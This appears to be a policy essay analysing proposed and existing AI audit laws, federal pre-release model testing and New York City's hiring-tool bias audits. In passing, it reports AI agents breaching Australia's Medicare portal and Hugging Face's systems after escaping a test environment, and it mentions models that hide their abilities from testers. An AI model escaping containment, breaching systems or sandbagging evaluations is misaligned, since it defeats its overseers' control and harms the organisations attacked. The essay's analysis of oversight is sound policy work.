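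A company counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold. Even a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI in three years would need neither audit if it had sold almost nothing. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This seems backwards, because algorithms are becoming more efficient, and a developer may soon be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

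The bill sets short deadlines once the system is running.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The IVO reports to the developer and the under secretary | At least every six months |
| The developer describes its planned corrections to the IVO | 14 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO gives its opinion of those corrections | 7 days after that |
| The developer sends the under secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion | 30 days after receiving the report |
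| The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO corrects an earlier finding that no longer holds | 7 days after deciding this |
| The developer reports a critical safety incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |

The IVO must send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. This clearly improves on the investigation at OpenAI's offices last summer, when OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside researchers' report.

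The system may be slower to start. The under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first licence is granted to one that can take on a client, so the requirement would never take effect if no IVO qualified.

### Following a weak framework perfectly

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, while an adequacy assessment also judges whether the promises were good enough. For example, if a company promised to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, a compliance audit would check whether it ran the test as promised, and an adequacy assessment would also judge whether the test could answer the question.

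| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | Two employees test the model for a week | Outside specialists test it for 12 weeks |
| What happened | Two employees tested it for a week | Specialists tested it for 11 weeks, then the company launched early |
| Compliance finding | Full compliance | A deviation to explain |
| Likely adequacy finding | Inadequate | Possibly adequate |

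Company B tested its model far more thoroughly but gets the worse compliance report, and it could face a fine in Illinois for breaking its framework. The auditor could recommend better ways for company A to follow its own rules, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether one week was enough. Company B's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less next year. Illinois would allow this if the company published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

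A compliance audit is still useful because a company that ignores its own rules under commercial pressure is dangerous, and outsiders have no other way to detect this. The FRONTIER Act would also have the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, but they might require only that a framework cover biological testing, without specifying how much. The adequacy assessment is supposed to address this problem, and whether it would depends largely on what the bill means by "adequate".

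### Can an auditor weigh benefits against catastrophe?

Under the bill, risk reduction is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, a model passes when

*B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a model has benefits of $20 billion a year, and its only possible catastrophe is an engineered disease that kills a million people. If the auditor values each life at $13 million, close to the figure some US agencies use, the loss is $13 trillion. The model passes if the yearly probability of that catastrophe is below 20/13,000, or about 1 in 650.

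The auditor now has to estimate that probability. One way is to multiply three numbers: how many serious attempts people will make each year, how often the model's safeguards will fail to stop them, and how often an attempt will succeed with the model's help. Testing can give a fair estimate of how often the safeguards will fail. The other two numbers depend on criminals' behavior and on biology, and experts could easily disagree about each by a factor of ten.

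| | Optimistic expert | Pessimistic expert |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share that get past the safeguards (tested) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that succeed | 1% | 10% |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected loss | $1.3 billion | $130 billion |
| Verdict, with benefits of $20 billion | Passes easily | Fails badly |

Both experts accept the same test results but reach opposite verdicts. They disagree about the two numbers that testing the model cannot measure, so more testing would not settle the dispute.

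The benefits are hard to estimate too, and the developer would supply much of the evidence. A more profitable or popular model could also pass while posing a higher risk. With benefits of $200 billion, the same arithmetic would allow about a 1 in 65 chance each year of killing a million people, which few people would call acceptable.

Comparing total benefits with total risk also lets developers skip safeguards that are well worth their cost. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $6.5 billion, but the definition doesn't require it because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk.

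IVOs would probably avoid the full calculation. To get a licence, an IVO has to submit a plan with its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the under secretary has to find every element adequate. An approved plan might, for example, set a maximum safeguard failure rate, which the IVO could measure. Each plan would then set its own standard, so two IVOs could apply different limits to similar models, and a developer would hire the more lenient one. The bill allows the under secretary to prevent this by putting common limits in the minimum requirements for assessments.

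### When an assessor finds a failure

The bill would fine a developer for refusing access, failing to hire an IVO or submitting misleading reports, but apparently not simply because the IVO found its risk reduction inadequate. The developer must state how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO must state whether that response is enough. If the IVO finds that it is not, the bill requires publication of the finding but does not clearly require the developer to fix the problem. The implementing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might add that requirement, although the phrase appears in a list of rules about the assessors.

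By contrast, a developer that breaks its own framework could owe $1 million a day. The bill therefore penalises developers more reliably for breaking their frameworks than for writing inadequate ones. Congress could fix this by making the IVO's recommendations binding unless the under secretary accepted the developer's reasons for rejecting them.

An adverse report might still have consequences elsewhere. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, or a "roadmap" for regulators. This gives companies a reason to fix faults, but also to put as little as possible in writing.

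The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power for emergencies. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, or restrict it to particular users or purposes. The secretary could also use this power without a referral from an IVO, and against any frontier developer, including one that spends billions but sells nothing.

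A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to 10 years in prison. The order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

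No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but if the secretary ignored an IVO's warning, the government could have no other legal way to act on that ground.

### Licences, immunity and redactions

The developer would choose and pay its IVO, an arrangement with a poor record in some other industries. The bill's main safeguard is the licence. To get one, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence, departed seriously from its approved plan, used obsolete methods or broke its other obligations.

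The under secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the adequacy test. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer had failed to make. This rule should discourage leniency, but it may encourage defensive reports. Listing 200 possible weaknesses makes an assessor more likely to have mentioned the one that later matters, but it also makes that one easier for the developer to miss.

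Lawsuits would put very little pressure on a licensed IVO. People could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would by definition be protected from liability. People who lost only property could not sue, even over wilful misconduct.

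Complete immunity for carelessness gives assessors more protection than necessary. Some protection is reasonable, because a single catastrophe could produce claims far larger than any assessor's assets, and few firms might enter the business without a limit. But a cap on damages would deal with that while leaving assessors some financial reason to be careful.

The federal government would see more than Illinois can. The under secretary and the attorney general could read an IVO's full report and supporting material on request. They and any state attorneys general who had opted in could also challenge excessive redactions in the public version, and the under secretary would have 30 days to rule. The bill is less clear about the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives officials only a redacted report, while another requires developers to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything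 they publish with redactions.

### Most failures in the three settings fall outside

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk almost identically. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The federal bill also counts help with cyberweapons. Both exclude the federal government's lawful activity.

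| Failure | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| A roll-matching tool wrongly flags 100,000 eligible voters | No. Nobody dies and no property is lost |
| A hospital assistant shows patients' test results to strangers | Almost certainly not. The harm is to privacy |
| A sepsis predictor misses hundreds of cases in a year | No. The deaths are separate incidents, and the tool is not a frontier model |
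| A targeting system recommends a school and an officer approves the strike | Probably not. A person made the decision, and lawful federal activity is excluded |
| An AI agent attacks hospital networks on its own and more than 50 patients die | Yes, if the agent runs on a frontier model |

The number of deaths alone is not enough. The Minab school strike reportedly killed far more than 50 people, but humans approved it. Even if a court found the strike unlawful, so that the federal exclusion did not apply, it would not involve any of the listed ways a model can contribute.

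The federal bill's incident rules cover a little more than its audits do. The bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while Illinois law does so only if someone is hurt or killed. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI might have had to report the breach within 72 hours, but to the US Department of Commerce rather than to Australia.

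A developer's audit could still help a county or hospital that builds on the developer's model, because it might reveal poor security or careless release decisions, which affect every customer. DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the public versions of Illinois's audit reports will influence businesses that build or buy such tools.

### Sponsors, OpenAI and the critics

Obernolte told Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, stressed that the bill targets only a handful of companies. Trahan wants Congress to act before the next major incident. In a statement on Capitol Releases, she said the sponsors had changed the draft in response to criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group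 that now supports the bill.

OpenAI has moved towards supporting compulsory audits, at least in public. In June it published a blueprint that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would write the main state laws into federal law and then *preempt* the states (stop them from making their own rules). It would also strengthen the government's own AI testing centre. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate.

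A company facing different rules in several states gains from a single federal law, but that doesn't make its support insincere. In one respect, OpenAI asked for more than the bill offers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted mandatory evaluations before deployment. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report before or at release, but it doesn't require an audit before release.

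Preemption has caused the most opposition. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described objections from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats within days of the draft's release. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Pritzker blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald.

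The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether "new" includes the Illinois audit requirement, which is already law but won't start until 2028.

The ban also covers developers that would have no federal audit. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years, including training one frontier model, would need an audit under Illinois law but fall below the federal spending threshold. If the bill displaced the Illinois law, the company would not have to be audited. Congress could avoid this by preempting state audits only where a federal audit applies. Illinois already allows for that kind of coordination by accepting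 compliance with a federal law if the state finds the federal audit and reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to its own.

The exceptions to preemption matter more for the three settings. States could still regulate how organisations use AI, protect privacy and civil rights, and set conditions for their own purchases. A state could therefore require an independent test of every AI signature checker that a county buys, or of every AI note-taker in a public hospital, as long as it didn't impose duties on the developer over how it trains or releases the underlying model.

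Cost is a weaker objection here than for small companies selling high-risk products in Europe. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so even a $5 million audit would be at most 0.5% of that spending. Continuous assessment would cost several times as much, but only very large developers would need it. Staff time and delay could cost more than the auditor's fee. The Center for Data Innovation's earlier objection, that companies should hire engineers instead of auditors, also has some force while AI safety specialists are scarce, because an IVO will want to hire the same people.

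People who want auditors to be more independent can point to S10373, a New York bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require a yearly audit under the RAISE Act and, from 2029, allow only state-accredited auditors. Regulators would specify how much access auditors get, and could make an auditor's staff wait before taking a job with a developer. The auditor would check whether the company's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings, and would publish the summary instead of the company. Illinois could adopt most of these modest changes before its first audits begin.

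### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again.

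New York's S10373 went to the state senate's technology committee when it was introduced. It had not become law by 22 July, when DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the country's only AI law requiring third-party audits. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which only requires state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work.

California has been considering rules for the assessors themselves. SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns independent verification organizations and a state AI standards commission. It passed the state senate on 27 January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that in June McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced they would amend SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 to work together, because they wanted common standards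 for outside assessments of both models and systems. Such rules could apply to auditors of a hospital's AI tool as well as auditors of frontier developers.

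## Government testing of models before release

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act would make developers wait for an audit before releasing a model. The US government does test some models before release, but only when the developer agrees. Several proposals would make these tests compulsory. They differ most on whether a bad result would stop the release.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for most government testing of models before release. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most proposals for its future predate the change and call it CAISI.

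CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the agency had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see how much help the model could give a criminal who found a way around the safeguards. With the safeguards on, the model may just refuse when a tester asks how to make a nerve agent. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

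CAISI therefore has fairly good access, but a developer can ignore its findings or leave the arrangement. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the agency had also stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. But it has about eight times CAISI's funding, and its researchers still publish their results, along with the limits on their own access.

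### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered a compulsory review of such models, according to CSIS, and Tech Policy Press reported that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI". The order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

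Under the order, agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with "other trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Since these partners get the model before the public does, officials may have it for more than 30 days before general release.

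The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month is at the short end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for their lowest level of assurance. It is long enough to run prepared tests and attack the safeguards, but probably too short to investigate a model that hides its abilities.

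The administration finished the detailed framework in August and shared it only with participating companies. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security facilities, limit which employees could use them and log who did.

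Exempting open models from testing before release is hard to justify on safety grounds. If testers find a serious fault after release, the developer of a closed model can fix the model or switch it off. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models.

The order's testing also covers only hacking. The order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals and other operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could therefore receive a model that the government had tested thoroughly for its ability to attack computers but never for how well it summarises a patient's history.

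### Secret benchmarks

Classifying the benchmarks keeps developers from training their models on the questions. It also keeps attackers from learning any useful methods that a realistic hacking test may contain.

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a classified test. Suppose a secret benchmark has 200 hacking tasks and the NSA designates any model that solves at least half. A new model solves 98, just below the threshold, but ten of the tasks are impossible because someone set up the target computers wrongly. The model really solved 98 of 190 tasks, or 52%, and should have been designated. If the benchmark were public, developers would probably notice the broken tasks within days, but because it is secret, the error could go unnoticed for years.

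The thresholds are classified, as are the questions, and the framework is unclassified but unpublished, according to The Next Web. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, has criticised the decision to withhold it. A White House official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its score without being able to check it.

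The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but it has much less reason to hide the rules that determine which models the order covers. A company can work out for itself whether it has passed the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, but it has to ask the government whether the order covers its model.

NIST's own work offers some alternatives. In July it unveiled a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The government could combine the two approaches by keeping its current questions secret, publishing the method and pass mark, and releasing old questions once it has replaced them. A second team with security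 clearances could also attempt the tasks by hand to identify any that are impossible.

### Proposals for compulsory tests

Mandatory outside evaluation has fared poorly in state legislatures. According to CSIS, New York lawmakers included it in the first version of the RAISE Act but later removed it, and California lawmakers did much the same with SB 53.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part. The condition is participation, so a poor result apparently would not stop a release by itself.

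OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the agency had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

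In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that "mandatory" in OpenAI's plan comes close to meaning "advisory". Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It is based on aviation regulation, and under it the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

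The think tank Third Way also wants to bar the release of any model that fails a pre-release review (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). CAISI or a licensed private assessor of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes could conduct the review. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, and would make any decision to block it temporary and reversible where possible.

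### One model under two rules

Suppose the law gives CAISI 60 days to evaluate a model, and a developer submits one with a serious gap in its safeguards. The dates below are invented.

| Day | CAISI can only advise | CAISI can refuse a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model | The developer submits the model |
| 40 | CAISI reports that a simple trick makes the model write working attack code, and recommends a repair | CAISI reports the same fault and refuses the licence |
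| 45 | The developer publishes the finding and its response, then releases the model | The developer works on a repair |
| 70 | The developer repairs the released model | The developer resubmits the model |
| 80 | Nobody has to check the repair | CAISI confirms that the repair works, and the developer releases the model |

If CAISI can only advise, criminals have 25 days to use the trick, and publishing the finding may help them discover it. Under the licensing rule, everyone waits another 35 days for the model, including hospitals and banks that would have used it to find flaws in their own systems. Sexton's proposal to give defenders the model first would reduce the harm from this delay.

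The two rules also treat a late evaluation differently. If CAISI needs 100 days to evaluate a model, OpenAI's plan lets the developer release it on day 60, before anyone knows the result. Under a strict licensing rule, the developer waits until day 100, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Under OpenAI's plan, a company that released a model after CAISI had publicly warned of a serious fault would risk its reputation, and the warning would be useful evidence in a lawsuit. This may be enough of a deterrent for ordinary faults, but Khan objects that disclosure and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

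The value of a power to block models depends on how accurate the tests are, though. Suppose 100 models come up for review, 10 of them dangerous, and the tests catch 8 of the dangerous ones but wrongly fail 18 of the 90 safe ones. CAISI would block 26 models, most of them safe, and let 2 dangerous ones through. Those mistakes may be tolerable if each block lasts a few weeks and leads to a closer look, but if it lasts a year, developers will have good reason to fight every finding in court.

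Sexton wants reviewers to determine whether a model is safe to release. The blind exercises with planted faults suggest that they can't do this reliably with current tests. They can show that a model fails in a specific way, and other testers can reproduce the failure. A law could therefore let CAISI block a model over a serious, reproducible failure without requiring CAISI to declare the models it doesn't block safe. A hospital or election office would then have less reason to mistake permission to release a model for proof that the model suits its work.

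### Capacity and speed

Developers' main practical objection is that a small agency would delay their releases. Budget figures for CAISI differ because some include a loan. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a government technology fund lent another $10 million over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a larger agency with its own high-security computing.

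| | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The same, with the loan | About $15 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Estimate by IFP | At least $84 million |
| Estimate by the Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |
| Proposal by Sexton | At least $100 million |

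Even the larger estimates may be too low. IFP assumes that most tests can run for many years without major updates, which seems optimistic because new models often make existing benchmarks obsolete.

The budget matters most if a missed deadline means automatic permission to release a model. Suppose five developers submit models on the same day, and CAISI has one team that needs 20 days for each. The team finishes three by the deadline on day 60, and the other two developers can release their models untested. A second team would allow CAISI to finish all five on time. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. Here, an extra 30 days would be enough to test the fourth model but not the fifth, so an extension is a poor substitute for a second team.

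CAISI couldn't build a testing team quickly with money alone. Khan expects a shortage of experts to limit it more than computing power, because it has to compete with AI companies' salaries. It would also have to hire people from those companies, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest. But only about five developers work at the frontier, and Khan argues that the government could test their models itself faster than it could build a new industry of private assessors.

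The House Science Committee has approved a bill from Representative Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Speed would be a problem even for a well-funded agency. Sexton concedes that developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. A compulsory test would need a short deadline and an exemption for minor updates. OpenAI's plan outlines both but defers the length of the deadline and the definition of a minor update.

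### Political influence

Giving the government power over releases would also give politicians a way to reward or punish companies. CAISI is not well protected from such political use. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House, and that two White House officials had been helping to manage the agency since April. By November the agency had no permanent head, and the White House had asked agency officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News.

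Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money. Both could happen, but an agency that cannot publish unwelcome results would be a poor auditor even with more money.

The government's lack of a formal power to block releases hasn't kept politics out of them either. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and effectively suspended access to it worldwide. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton asks whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, would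 have been treated the same way, or whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The known facts don't establish the motive, and the government's failure to publish a technical finding that anyone could check is itself a problem.

Private assessors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they judged would pay them. The government could instead keep the testing and separate it from the decision on whether to block a model. CAISI's director could serve a fixed term and publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date, whatever the result. A different official would make the blocking decision and give written reasons, and the decision could be appealed quickly. A president could still overrule the testers, but the public would see what they had found.

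### Models that stay inside the company

A test tied to public release misses models that a company uses only internally, which can also do harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems escaped from a test environment, so testing them only at public release could have been too late. A rule that covers only released models might even encourage a developer to keep its strongest model for internal work and sell a weaker one.

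CAISI has already tested some unreleased models by agreement. OpenAI's blueprint would go further by requiring regular outside assessments that cover powerful models used internally, but the assessors would have no power to stop that use.

The law could require a test when a developer first lets a model above a set level of ability act on its own on company systems or the internet. This would address the common objection that companies train too many experimental versions for an agency to test them all, because most would never reach that point. The developer would have to record the ones that did.

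*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would put independent examiners inside AI companies. It compares them with the examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and with the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. The new examiners could see a risky internal deployment as it began, without waiting for the company to submit anything. Examiners who work beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so the government would probably need to rotate examiners between companies.

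## New York City's hiring-tool audits: a compulsory AI audit law in practice

Most compulsory AI audits are still proposals or belong to laws that have not taken effect. New York City has enforced one since July 2023, for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The law does not cover elections, the armed forces or health records, but researchers and state auditors have already checked its results.

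New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

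Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

If the tool gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have to pass 40 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

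The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1 for every group.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, as if they were looking for work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants in these searches, which took place in late 2023. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

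The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have emailed their notices after people applied, or may have been hiding a bad result. An outsider can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

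The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so an employer with a bad result may save money by breaking the law and not publishing it.

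Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favorable result is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios. The researchers could find a 2024 successor to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tools, but others had probably skipped that year's audit.

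### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

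Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Both work for DCI, which carries out such audits. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither review covered companies that had not published one.

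The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department received very few complaints and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when so many calls are misdirected and applicants who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

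The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

The comptroller's findings stop in June 2025, and the department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plans for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

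### Why the law caught so little

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. These hypothetical employers all use the same tool.

| How the employer chooses | Does the law cover the tool? |
|---|---|
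| By the tool's score alone | Yes |
| Score 40%, interview 30%, work history 30% | Yes |
| Score 30%, interview 40%, work history 30% | No |

The second employer could escape the audit by moving ten points of weight from the score to the interview, and no applicant would know. A county could similarly argue that its staff, rather than its signature-checking software, decide which ballots to reject. A military command could keep a targeting tool out of the Pentagon's assessments by limiting how many people use it. Lawmakers narrowed the hiring law's scope late in the drafting, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claims to use it. That rule seems better, because an outsider can check a tool's output much more easily than the weight a manager gives it.

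Auditors also lack data. Most employers lease their hiring tools, so neither employers nor auditors can directly see how the vendor built and trained the tools. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law permits invented test data when real data are scarce, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so the ratios calculated from those scores did not measure how the tool treated applicants.

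Even audits of real applicants have gaps, because many people don't state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. If *n* people in a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* more applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

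Suppose the tool selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B (90 of 200 people), which gives group B an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not report their group. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 30% (90 of 300) and its ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

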